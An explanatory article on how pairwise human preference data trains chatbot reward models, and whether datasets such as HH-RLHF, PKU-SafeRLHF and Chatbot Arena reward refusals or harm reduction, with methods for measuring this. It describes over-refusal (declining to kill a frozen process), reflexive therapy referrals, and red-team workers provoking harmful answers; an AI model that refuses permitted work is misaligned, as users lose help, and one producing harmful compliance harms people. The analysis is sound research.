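# Whether human preference data rewards harmlessness: refusals and harm reduction across datasets

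## How pairwise choices become a reward signal

A chatbot starts out as a language model that has learned to continue text, and its developers then tune it to answer people well. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so much of this tuning relies on preference data. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the developers shift the chatbot towards the kind of answer people pick. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have often assumed that these choices also reward safe behaviour.

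Human raters favour refusals in some datasets but not in others. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven widely used datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters favour answers that refuse violent or illegal requests. On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a public site where visitors put their own prompts to two anonymous models and vote, the strongest preference is against refusals. Developers commonly mix datasets like these when they tune a model, so they may be giving it contradictory signals. Whether human preference data rewards harmlessness therefore has to be checked separately for each dataset, which requires some knowledge of how these choices are used to train a chatbot.

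### From a choice to a score

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two candidate answers, and a label that records which answer the rater preferred. The label is less detailed than the rater's judgement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which produced HH-RLHF, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer. They then discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the remaining labels don't distinguish a rater who found one answer a little more polite from one who found an answer monstrous.

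The label is also purely relative. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct or good, only better than the alternative. If both answers explain how to forge a prescription, one of them is still labeled as preferred.

To get from such choices to scores, the field uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, derives it as follows. Give every answer a latent strength p, which must be positive, and suppose that

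P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

An answer of strength 4 then beats an answer of strength 1 four times out of five. A neural network naturally outputs numbers of either sign, so write each strength as e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives the usual form of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both would not change it, so the scores have no zero point below which an answer counts as bad.

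The formula can also be used to convert a win rate into a score gap. If one type of answer wins a share w of its comparisons with another, the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(w / (1 − w)). An answer type that wins 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so it scores ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than the other. One that wins 28% scores about 0.94 lower. Bai and colleagues multiply the gap by roughly 174 to convert it to an Elo difference, the measure used in chess.

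| Share of comparisons won | Odds of winning | Reward gap | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0.39 | −0.94 | −164 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 71 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 | 241 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 | 512 |

The reward gap converted from an overall win rate can differ from the average gap across prompts. Suppose an answer type wins 99% of its comparisons on half the prompts and 61% on the other half. Its overall win rate is 80%, which converts to a gap of 1.39, but the average of its two gaps is about 2.5. The converted figure is the single gap that would reproduce the overall win rate, and it can hide a minority of prompts on which raters are nearly unanimous.

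The model is an assumption about how people judge. Lambert calls it a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". In a later lecture of the same course (Lambert, in *Lecture 8*), he lists ways people depart from it: their preferences change over time, depend on the framing of the comparison, and are sometimes circular. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, giving each answer a single score cannot represent those preferences.

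### Fitting the reward model and tuning the policy

A reward model is a model that learns from preference pairs to give each answer a score. The common recipe takes a language model, adds a final layer that outputs one number, and reads off that number at the end of the answer. For each pair, training then tries to reduce the loss

−ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

When the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.22 if the chosen answer already scores 1.39 higher than the rejected one, and rises to 1.61 if it scores 1.39 lower. In the latter case, the next training step moves the scores towards the order the rater gave.

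When raters disagree, the loss determines how large the score gap should be. Suppose raters pick type A answers over type B answers in 80% of pairs. Widening the gap lowers the loss a little on those pairs and raises it a lot on the other 20%. The average loss is lowest when sigmoid(gap) equals 0.8, which again gives a gap of 1.39. A well-fitted reward model therefore reproduces the size of a majority as well as its direction. The fit is decent in practice, since Bai and colleagues found that reward models fitted only to helpfulness choices predicted win rates very accurately, while those fitted to a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness choices were slightly under-confident, meaning their score gaps were somewhat too small.

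Some developers have also tried to use the strength of each preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss, so a pair rated 5 against 2 needed a wider gap than a close call. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains at scale. With plain binary labels, a choice rejecting dangerous instructions counts as much as a choice about bullet points.

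The loss has no term for harm. The reward model learns whatever separates chosen answers from rejected ones, and it combines helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length into one score. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a trait that correlates with the raters' choices even if the trait was not the reason for them. If the safer answers in a dataset are also vague, raters who dislike vagueness can lower the score for safety without thinking about safety.

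The chatbot now enters as the policy, the thing that developers tune to earn a high score. It writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it began, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically stayed below 0.1, far less than the 0.94 in the example above. They thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary.

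Tuning does not preserve the raters' proportions, and it can turn a moderate majority among them into something close to a rule in the chatbot. If refusals win 28% of their comparisons, a policy that copied the raters would still refuse fairly often, but a policy that maximises the score does better by never refusing. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the starting odds between two answers are multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their reward scores. For a gap of 0.94, the multiplier is about 2.6 when β is 1 and over 12,000 when β is 0.1. Training runs can stop well short of the optimum, and there is good reason to stop early, because Bai and colleagues found that reward scores became a less reliable guide to human judgement as they rose.

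Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with each answer's score proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the starting model.

### Refusing a request and reducing harm

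The field's vocabulary for good behaviour comes largely from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task "as long as this isn't harmful", asks for details it lacks, and redirects ill-informed requests. A harmless one avoids offensive and discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises harmlessness as causing no offence and giving no dangerous assistance. Askell and colleagues knew these terms were loose and expected judgements of harm to vary with culture, user and setting. Bai and colleagues mostly let their raters interpret the words as they saw fit.

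Refusal is one of several parts of harmlessness in that list, so counting refusals alone is a poor way to measure safety, even though they are by far the easiest part to count. Four invented cases show why.

- A user asks how to build a bomb and the chatbot declines. This refusal is warranted, and it does less harm than any set of instructions would.
- A user asks how to kill a frozen process on a laptop, and the chatbot declines because of the word "kill". This is over-refusal: the user goes without help and nobody is any safer.
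- A user asks how to lose ten kilograms in a week. The chatbot explains why that pace is dangerous and sets out a slower plan. It has refused nothing, and the answer is both safe and useful.
- The same user gets a regimen of fasting and laxatives. This answer complies and does harm.

Neither of the two diet answers refuses, yet one is plainly less harmful, and counting refusals would not capture that difference. Harm reduction here means being the less harmful of two answers, whether or not either refuses, so it requires a comparison, while refusal is a feature of a single answer. A dataset can therefore reward harm reduction and punish refusal at once, if its raters prefer the slower diet plan and dislike refusals to help with a frozen laptop.

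Bai and colleagues observed that a bare "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on harmful prompts, since the policy only has to learn to recognise them. Some of their early policies also recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They had wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". They could not tell from a high harmlessness score alone which of these behaviours they had trained. Refusals also do not fully explain voters' preferences on Chatbot Arena, where Movva and colleagues found that a preference for sexual content persisted after they removed every pair in which either answer refused outright.

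### Where safety can drop out of a dataset

Movva and colleagues write the process that generates a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(answer A, answer B | prompt) × Pr(label | answer A, answer B, prompt).

Someone supplies prompts, one or more models produce candidate answers to each, and a rater picks between the answers. Whoever builds the dataset decides how each step is done, and any of these decisions can leave safety unrewarded.

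If the prompts are all harmless requests, such as for a cover letter or a pasta recipe, hardly any pair bears on harm. A reward model trained on these pairs may still prefer harmful answers. When Bai and colleagues tested reward models that had learned mainly from helpfulness choices, the models did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer. Presumably they had learned to reward compliance with ordinary requests and kept rewarding it when the requests were dangerous.

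Comparisons on risky prompts cannot show whether raters prefer harmlessness if the two answers are equally safe, as when both refuse or both comply to the same degree. The rater then chooses on tone or length. Bradley-Terry training depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so whatever the answers share cancels out. Movva and colleagues call a trait a measurable preference when it varies between the two answers in a dataset's pairs, because only then can the labels reward or punish it. In their example, if the two answers to each prompt always share the same outlook, whether secular or traditional, the dataset cannot measure which outlook people prefer, however many raters take part.

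How the answers in a pair differ depends much on how the developer generates them. PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contentious topics, sampled answers from 21 different models, and its pairs often differ in whether the chatbot engages with a topic or declines. Community Alignment, another dataset, gave raters the same instruction as PRISM but prompted a single model for four answers with diverse values. Those answers differ mostly in content, and much less in style or refusal. A developer can inspect such differences before paying for any labels.

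Finally, even when the prompts are risky and the answers differ in safety, raters may choose the more harmful answer, and the reward model then learns to score such answers higher. A trait is an expressed preference when it predicts which answer raters chose, whether they favored or avoided it, so harmfulness is an expressed preference in this case. Collecting more votes from the same people only makes the estimate of that preference more precise.

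A null result is harder to interpret than a reversed one. If harm reduction fails to predict the labels, the raters may have been indifferent to it, or they may have seen almost no pairs in which the two answers differed in harm reduction. Indifference calls for new instructions or new raters, while a shortage of such pairs calls for new prompts or more varied answers.

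## What raters were asked to reward in each dataset

A developer can often learn from a dataset's documentation, before measuring any labels, whether its raters had a reason to reward safety. The relevant details are who wrote the prompts, where the answers came from, who judged them and by what instruction, and how the released file records those judgments. The recording format matters in HH-RLHF because the harmlessness workers marked the worse of two answers, so anyone who gets the order wrong will train a reward model to prefer harm.

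### HH-RLHF: two collections with opposite instructions

Anthropic built HH-RLHF from two collections. In both, paid workers chatted with a language model and chose between two answers at each turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen answer. For the helpfulness collection, Bai and colleagues asked workers to seek help with any text-based task, such as editing a document or talking through a decision, and to pick the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness collection, they gave workers an instruction sheet headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things" and asked them to red-team the model, which means deliberately provoking bad behaviour, and to pick the more harmful answer.

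The core set has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, with answers from a 52-billion-parameter model that had not gone through RLHF. Later rounds added almost only helpfulness data. In one round, the model wrote several answers to each message, usually 16, and a reward model filtered them, which added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. In another, workers talked to chatbots that Anthropic had already tuned with RLHF, which added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming data.

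Harmlessness accounts for about 27% of the 162,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF, so a statistic computed over the whole file will mostly describe helpfulness. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the released data, found nearly the same split. About 95% of the harmlessness comparisons come from the earliest model, so they contain few answers from a chatbot that had learned to handle dangerous requests well. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the voting site, counts conversations instead of comparisons and lists 338,704 for HH-RLHF, presumably because every pair contains two transcripts.

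About 80% of the data came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest from freelancers on Upwork. Bai and colleagues recruited US-based Turk workers and chose the regulars by how well they wrote, guessing that people who held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. Around 30 of these "select" workers received daily guidance. A larger, less closely supervised group received mainly red-team tasks, so many of the harmlessness labels probably came from the workers with the least guidance. Most workers who answered a survey described themselves as white, including 82% of the 115 respondents in the larger group and 68% of the 28 select respondents.

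None of these workers had a definition of harm to apply. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the red-team prompts into ten clusters, among them racist language, theft, violence, drugs, privacy and harmful pranks. One cluster consisted of prompts unlikely to provoke anything harmful, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. At an intermediate stage, Anthropic also sent its select workers suggestions, which included treating factual inaccuracy as a harm and trying nonsense questions, such as why machine screws matter when cooking pasta. A "less harmful" label may therefore sometimes mean that the answer was more accurate.

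According to the extended version of the helpfulness guide, the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Under these instructions, workers should have rewarded warranted refusals. But Chehbouni and colleagues found that the conversations in the helpfulness dataset are mostly about subjects like cooking, history and holidays, where the instructions would seldom apply. That may be why reward models trained mainly on these workers' choices judged harm so badly.

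### Conversations that go from bad to worse

Helpfulness conversations improve as they go on because each new turn follows the better answer, whereas the picking rule for red-team conversations makes them get worse.

Suppose a worker asks how to break into a neighbour's car. One answer declines, and the other gives a warning but hints that old door locks are weak. The worker picks the hint, as instructed, and asks for details. The chatbot has now begun to help, so the next choice may be between vague details and precise ones. If the conversation had continued from the refusal, the data could have shown how a chatbot keeps refusing or persuades the user to drop the idea. This design allows such exchanges mainly when both answers decline.

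A typical conversation contains about four comparisons, so roughly three in four come after the worker has already steered the chatbot towards harm at least once. Bai and colleagues wanted workers to be free to fully trick and exploit the model, which suited Anthropic's separate research on harmful behaviour, but they judged the design "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". Beyond the first turn, their models learned what to avoid but never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request might look like. This helps explain why a bare refusal could score so well and why the "hostage negotiator" they wanted was hard to train.

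They advised other developers to have users pick the answer that moves the conversation in the better direction. When Anthropic tried an early version of this, some workers found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful answer, which often led to errors in the data. A developer who takes the advice therefore needs to explain this tension to workers and should check whether they have followed the instructions.

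### Which answer counts as chosen

Each record in the public release has one text marked as chosen and another marked as rejected. Chehbouni and colleagues report that workers had to identify the most harmful answer, yet they read the chosen side of the 42,000 harmlessness conversations as the less harmful one. These statements can both be true only if Anthropic swapped the order, so that the worker's pick became the rejected answer.

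Other evidence also suggests that the chosen answers are the less harmful ones. Movva and colleagues found that the released labels favor refusals, and they would very likely have found the opposite if the chosen answers were the more harmful ones. Anthropic must also have treated the less harmful answers as the preferred ones in its own training, because Bai and colleagues' reward models gave lower scores to utterances that annotators had marked as harmful in an outside set of chatbot conversations.

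Even so, anyone using the file should read a few dozen pairs before training on it. A reward model trained on swapped pairs would predict the swapped labels as accurately as a correct model predicts correct ones, so the usual check on held-out data would not reveal the mistake.

After the swap, the chosen answer is only the less harmful of the two, and it may still be bad. Workers in this collection had to judge harm alone, so an incoherent answer could rank above a fluent harmful one and become an example of good behaviour.

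### PKU-SafeRLHF: separate verdicts on the same pair

For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) at Peking University had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately on the same two answers. In their example, a user asks for the most effective poisons, and the answer that complies is more helpful while the refusal is safer. The dataset also includes a combined label, for which annotators made a new judgement weighing the two qualities against each other. It contains 166,800 preference pairs in total.

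Language models wrote at least 78% of the 44,600 prompts from examples and safety guidelines that the researchers had prepared for each category of harm, and raters wrote none of them. Three Llama-family models generated the answers. The researchers had given these models basic instruction tuning and deliberately avoided ready-made chat models. For each prompt, they generated one answer at default settings and ten more at a higher temperature, which makes word choices more random, and kept good answers that differed from one another.

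The result is a dataset in which safety varies a great deal. Annotators marked 54% of some 265,000 answers as safe and 46% as unsafe, and assigned the unsafe ones to 19 harm categories, such as cybercrime, privacy violation and animal abuse. They also graded severity, on a scale that drew partly on film and video-game ratings:

- Minor harm has short-term effects on individuals, who recover without outside help.
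- Moderate harm usually breaks the law, and may hurt individuals badly or do limited damage to a group. It calls for government or professional intervention.
- Severe harm often targets groups, does widespread and lasting damage, and requires national or international resources.

Nearly three quarters of the unsafe answers are graded moderate. Unlike pairwise choices, these labels record whether an answer is unsafe in itself, so a developer can use them to find pairs in which both answers are unsafe and the preferred one is only less bad.

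The annotators were 28 full-time workers with experience of labelling text for commercial language models. They labelled the data jointly with AI, so the labels are not purely human judgements. Ji and colleagues credit this joint process with making the labels more consistent. In the data for their model of harm, Ji and colleagues record the more harmful answer as the winner, because that model has to give harmful answers higher scores. Movva and colleagues analysed the release with the combined label, so their results for PKU-SafeRLHF reflect a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, not annotators' views on harm alone.

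### Datasets with no instruction about harm

Chatbot Arena lets visitors judge answers by their own standards. They can keep chatting until they can pick a winner, and they learn the models' names only after voting. Chiang and colleagues explain that a consistent grading rubric is hard to establish across so many people, so they ask only which answer is better. Visitors can also choose "tie" or "both are bad". They can use "both are bad" to reject two dangerous answers or two refusals, but that vote has no winner, so it cannot supply a preference pair.

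By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, with 77% of conversations in English. Movva and colleagues used two later releases, labelled 100K and 140K. An automatic filter flagged 3% of user requests as unsafe, which would be roughly 7,000 of 240,000 votes. That small share is still enough to show how voters treat risky requests. No one has told these voters to penalize harmful answers or to excuse refusals.

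PRISM and Community Alignment asked participants to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM encouraged contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and its participants ranked answers from four of its 21 models at each turn. In their analysis, Movva and colleagues kept only the top-ranked and bottom-ranked answers. Contentious subjects are not necessarily dangerous, and a chatbot that declines to discuss abortion withholds a view or information but seldom prevents harm. PRISM's labels can therefore be informative about refusal but have little bearing on harm reduction.

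Community Alignment was the largest dataset in Movva and colleagues' analysis, and three quarters of its annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Some annotators also explained why they preferred an answer, so developers can check directly whether safety influenced the choice. It probably seldom did, since the four answers to each prompt mostly differ in content.

Stanford Human Preferences pairs Reddit comments and uses readers' upvotes to label which one is preferred, so nobody told the raters what to reward. Following guidance from the dataset's creators, Movva and colleagues required the preferred comment to have at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. They also took no more than 1,000 pairs from each forum so that a few busy communities would not dominate. The upvote thresholds make it more likely that readers favoured the preferred comment,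 but upvotes also depend on how many people saw it, and readers can upvote a comment for being funny as well as for giving sound advice. Because people wrote both comments, the standard chatbot refusal will hardly ever appear.

The Tulu 3 mixture combines material from several sources, including answers from the model being trained and from other models, so it has no single rater pool or instruction. Some preference datasets take their labels from a language model acting as judge; Chiang and colleagues class the well-known UltraFeedback as a synthetic approximation of human preferences. Drawing conclusions about people from Tulu 3 requires tracing each component's labels to their source and setting aside those that came from an AI judge.

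### What each design predicts

HH-RLHF's red-team workers, Chatbot Arena's visitors and the participants in PRISM and Community Alignment all judged answers to messages they had written themselves. Writing the prompt does not by itself determine whether someone rewards harmlessness. The red-team workers were told to look for harm and did not need a guide to burglary, whereas a visitor to Chatbot Arena has no instructions and may well want what the message asks for.

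Labels should reward harmlessness when a dataset's builders tell raters to judge harm, but they could go either way when users judge answers to their own requests by their own standards. This predicts only the direction of the preference, because its size also depends on how often the two answers differ in safety and how carefully raters worked.

A developer can also use the prediction to interpret a surprising result. If the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF appeared to favour harmful answers, the developer would first suspect a swapped file or careless labelling, because the instruction points so clearly the other way. The same result on Chatbot Arena could be explained without such an error.

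| Dataset | Prompts from | Answers from | Judges and instruction | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness (44,000 pairs) | Red-team workers | Almost entirely one model before RLHF | The same workers, picking the more harmful answer | A reward for harm reduction, including bare refusals and useless answers |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness (118,000 pairs) | Workers seeking help | Models before and after RLHF | The same workers, picking the more helpful and honest answer | A penalty for over-refusal, and little evidence about harm |
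| PKU-SafeRLHF (166,800 pairs) | Mostly language models, by harm category | Three Llama-family models | 28 annotators working with AI; separate and combined verdicts | A reward for harm reduction in the harmlessness label, but not necessarily in the helpfulness label |
| Chatbot Arena (about 240,000 votes by January 2024) | Visitors | Over 50 models | The same visitors, with no rubric | No presumption that harmlessness wins |
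| PRISM | Participants, often on contested topics | 21 models | The same participants, ranking four answers | Evidence about declining to engage, and less about harm |
| Community Alignment | Participants, guided by their values | One model, prompted for diverse values | The same participants, comparing four answers | Little evidence about refusal or harm |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Other Reddit users | Readers' upvotes, with no instruction | The tastes of each forum, and almost nothing about chatbot refusals |
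| Tulu 3 mixture | Several sources | The model under training and others | Different for each component | No prediction about people until the origin of the labels is clear |

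## How to measure a dataset's preference for refusal and harm reduction

A dataset's documentation may suggest that its preference labels favor refusal and harm reduction, but only the labels can confirm it. For a first indication, the analyst can count how often a refusal is chosen over an answer that complies, and how often the less harmful of two answers is chosen. Most preference datasets don't record which answers are refusals or how harmful they are, so the analyst has to add those annotations first.

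### Labelling answers and counting wins

The analyst first marks whether each answer is a refusal, then compares the two answers in each pair and records which is less harmful, or that they don't differ. The analyst also labels whether each prompt warrants a refusal, to separate warranted refusals from over-refusals. Whoever assigns these labels should not know which answer the rater chose.

For datasets with tens of thousands of pairs, analysts usually use a language model to identify refusals. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" takes less computation, but it misses unusually worded refusals and wrongly flags condolences. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that a language model judge worked better than keyword matching. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B about each answer twice and counted a refusal if either verdict was yes, which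 should miss few refusals but produce more false alarms. They also counted empty or garbled output as refusal. That is reasonable for their task, in which chatbots edited texts, but in preference data it would mix broken answers with deliberate refusals.

Judges make mistakes and often disagree. In *RAW*, a study of how users react to refusals, Kireyev (2026) labelled chatbot logs with two judges that agreed on 89% of answers. The second judge was needed partly because a content filter blocked some requests to the first. Dropping the blocked answers would probably remove many of the most harmful ones.

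High agreement can also mislead when refusals are rare. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits preference data encourage, compared judges with two human annotators on 101 pairs from Chatbot Arena. The humans, both members of the research team, agreed 98% of the time on whether the refusal trait applied to a pair, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with their combined verdict 97% of the time. But a judge that never found a refusal would also have scored highly. Corrected for chance, the agreement between the two humans was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. A sample with many suspected refusals is therefore worth reading in addition to a random one.

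The same check covered no harm traits, and scores for these may depend more on the choice of judge. When Findeis and colleagues compared ten chatbots with GPT-4o and replaced the Gemini judge with one from Anthropic, scores for containing less harmful information changed by up to 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores for refusal changed by at most 0.01, but offensive prompts had been filtered out of that test, so it probably contained few refusals for the judges to disagree about.

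The raw win rate of refusals is the share of pairs the refusal wins, among pairs in which exactly one answer refuses. It depends on how ties are counted. If the refusal wins 20 of 100 such pairs, loses 50 and ties 30, its win rate is 29% without the ties and 35% if each tie counts as half a win. If ties stay in the total but never count as wins, the rate is 20%, and refusals that won as often as they lost would score 35%, not 50%.

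Published figures do not all treat ties the same way. Kireyev cites a study of Chatbot Arena by Pasch (2025) in which ethical refusals cut an answer's win rate from 36% to 8%. Without ties, answers on the site would win half of their comparisons on average, so the 36% probably counts ties as non-wins, in which case the 8% would be higher if ties were excluded. Movva and colleagues leave ties out when they estimate what raters prefer, which also matches the data a reward model normally learns from. An analyst who does the same should still report the number of ties, and should count "both are bad" votes separately, since they may come from people who disliked a refusal and its harmful alternative equally.

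### Holding length constant

Refusals are usually short, and raters in many datasets favour longer answers. A low win rate for refusals may therefore be partly a penalty for brevity. A logistic regression can estimate the two effects separately:

Pr(y = 1) = sigmoid(α + βz + γx).

Here y is 1 if the rater chose answer A and 0 if the rater chose B. The trait difference z is +1 if only A refuses, −1 if only B refuses and 0 otherwise, and x is A's word count minus B's. The constant α captures any preference for the answer that comes first, and it should be near zero if the analyst shuffled the order. β measures the preference for refusal at equal length, and γ measures the preference for length.

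Like the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model, β is measured in log-odds. If refusals win 28% of comparisons at equal length, β is −0.94. To express it as a win-rate change, drop the pairs in which z is zero and calculate

sigmoid(α + β + γx) − sigmoid(α − β + γx)

for each remaining pair, then take the average. This compares an answer's predicted chance of winning when it is the one that refuses with its chance when its rival refuses. When α and x are zero, the result is 28% − 72%, a win-rate change of −44 percentage points.

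Movva and colleagues get the same figure with a different coding. They set the trait variable to 1 if A has more of the trait and to 0 if B does, then subtract sigmoid(α + γx) from sigmoid(α + β + γx). This makes β twice as large as it is with values of +1 and −1, and α is no longer near zero because it describes the pairs in which B has more of the trait. Using their formula with +1 and −1 would give only about half the change.

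The correction for length can be substantial. Suppose refusals win 28% of the time, which is a log-odds of −0.94, but are 200 words shorter than the competing answers, and each extra 100 words adds 0.15 to the log-odds of winning. Length then accounts for −0.30 of the −0.94. The remaining β is −0.64, and the win-rate change shrinks from −44 to about −30 points.

Controlling for length can also remove part of the penalty for refusing, because a refusal is short as a result of withholding what the user asked for. And if nearly every refusal in a dataset is much shorter than its rival, the regression has few pairs of similar length to compare and relies on the assumption that length has the same effect everywhere. It is therefore worth reporting both the raw win rate, which shows how often refusals win in the data, and the adjusted one, which shows whether raters disfavour them for reasons other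 than length.

For harm reduction the regression is the same, with z set to +1 if A is the less harmful answer and −1 if B is. On dangerous prompts the less harmful answer is often a refusal, so an analyst who tests harm alone may also measure the effect of refusing. The analyst can put both traits in the same regression or, more cleanly, remove every pair that contains a refusal. Movva and colleagues lost only 8.8% of the Chatbot Arena data this way. But if every less harmful answer in a dataset is a refusal, no regression can separate the two preferences.

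Each estimate also needs an error margin. Many analysts resample the pairs thousands of times and look at how much the estimate varies, but this treats each vote as independent, and a few visitors may cast hundreds of votes. Kireyev groups conversations by user where the logs allow it, and grouping votes by visitor makes sense for the same reason.

### Finding traits without naming them first

*What's in My Human Feedback?* finds recurring differences between answers and names them afterwards. This method can reveal that raters also punish moralising or reward sexual content, which someone who tests only refusal and harm will not discover.

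1. Prepare the pairs. Movva and colleagues shuffle the order of the two answers and remove requests with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness could dominate the choice. This also removes most refusals of coding requests, so the method says little about over-refusal there.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and subtract B's embedding from A's. The result represents how the two answers differ.
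3. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that translates each difference into 32 features, sets all but the strongest to zero and reconstructs the original difference from the rest. About four features per pair stay active on average. A feature is positive if A has more of the trait and negative if B does.
4. For each feature, show a language model five pairs with values in the top 5% and ask what distinguishes the two answers. Repeat this with different examples to get five candidate descriptions, such as "fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing".
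5. Test each description. A second language model reads the description and 300 new pairs in which the feature is active, and decides which answer fits it better: +1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for neither. The correlation between these verdicts and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. Keep the best candidate, and discard the feature if even that correlation could be due to chance, with a stricter threshold because there are many features to test.
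6. Run the length-controlled regression on each surviving feature, without ties, and convert the result to a win-rate change.

Steps 2 to 5 don't use the raters' choices, so they yield measurable preferences, and tied pairs are as useful in these steps as any others. Only the regression uses the raters' choices and identifies expressed preferences.

The limit on active features makes the result readable by pushing the autoencoder to represent each pair with a few recurring differences instead of spreading the information over all 32 features. Movva and colleagues compared the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data without such a limit. On average, 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features had a description that passed the fidelity test, against 4.9 of the 32 principal components. They also tried up to 128 features, which gave more detail but more repetition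 and predicted the votes no better.

A description can pass the test and still be imprecise. The average fidelity was 0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and Movva and colleagues treat descriptions as starting points for reading the data. A feature called "refuses user's request" might also be active for apologies or short answers. Reading pairs with high, middling and low values will usually reveal this. Some evidence suggests that the features reflect what raters care about. In Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices, 60% of explanations matched at least one of the pair's four most active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. On HH-RLHF, features about refusing harmful requests also reappeared when Movva and colleagues changed the embedding model or the random starting point.

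Each dataset gets its own autoencoder, so a feature from HH-RLHF has no exact counterpart in Chatbot Arena. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues turned selected feature descriptions into named traits. They had a judge mark which answer showed each trait more in 10,000 random pairs per dataset, then ran the same regression on those marks. A developer can likewise combine the methods by discovering a trait and then labelling it directly.

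*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) describes another way to find traits without a prior list. A language model reads preference pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method groups similar principles, tests them and keeps a short list from which a language model can best reconstruct the original votes. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, taking the top ten traits from each on five datasets. Of the 50 traits from their method, 43 significantly predicted the votes, compared with 28 of the 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which also missed the preference for unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena. They found that *Inverse Constitutional AI* tended to produce broader principles, and they consider the two methods complementary.

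### Trait preference strength

Feedback Forensics answers a slightly different question: how much does a trait matter across a whole dataset? For each trait, a judge picks the answer that shows it more, or picks neither or both. The default list has 40 traits and keeps refusal apart from harm, with "refuses to answer the question" and "contains less harmful information" as separate entries. Findeis and colleagues then compare the judge's picks with the human votes:

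trait preference strength = κ × relevance.

Relevance is the share of all pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other. If the two answers differ in refusal in 500 of 10,000 pairs, relevance is 0.05.

The other factor, Cohen's kappa (κ), measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of pairs in which the rater and the judge picked the same answer, excluding pairs that either one called a tie. Findeis and colleagues set chance agreement at 0.5, which simplifies the formula to κ = 2 × agreement − 1. κ is 1 if raters always choose the refusal, 0 if they choose it half the time, and −1 if they never choose it. When the human votes contain no ties, the whole measure equals the number of pairs in which the refusal won minus the number in which it lost, divided by the number of all pairs in the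 dataset.

The usual version of κ estimates chance agreement from how often each side picks the first or second answer. This estimate is wrong here because the judge sees the answers in random order. In MultiPref, a dataset with votes from humans and an AI, 77% of the votes went to the answer stored second. Because of this imbalance, the usual version counted much of the agreement as chance, and the strength for conciseness shrank from −0.29 to −0.06.

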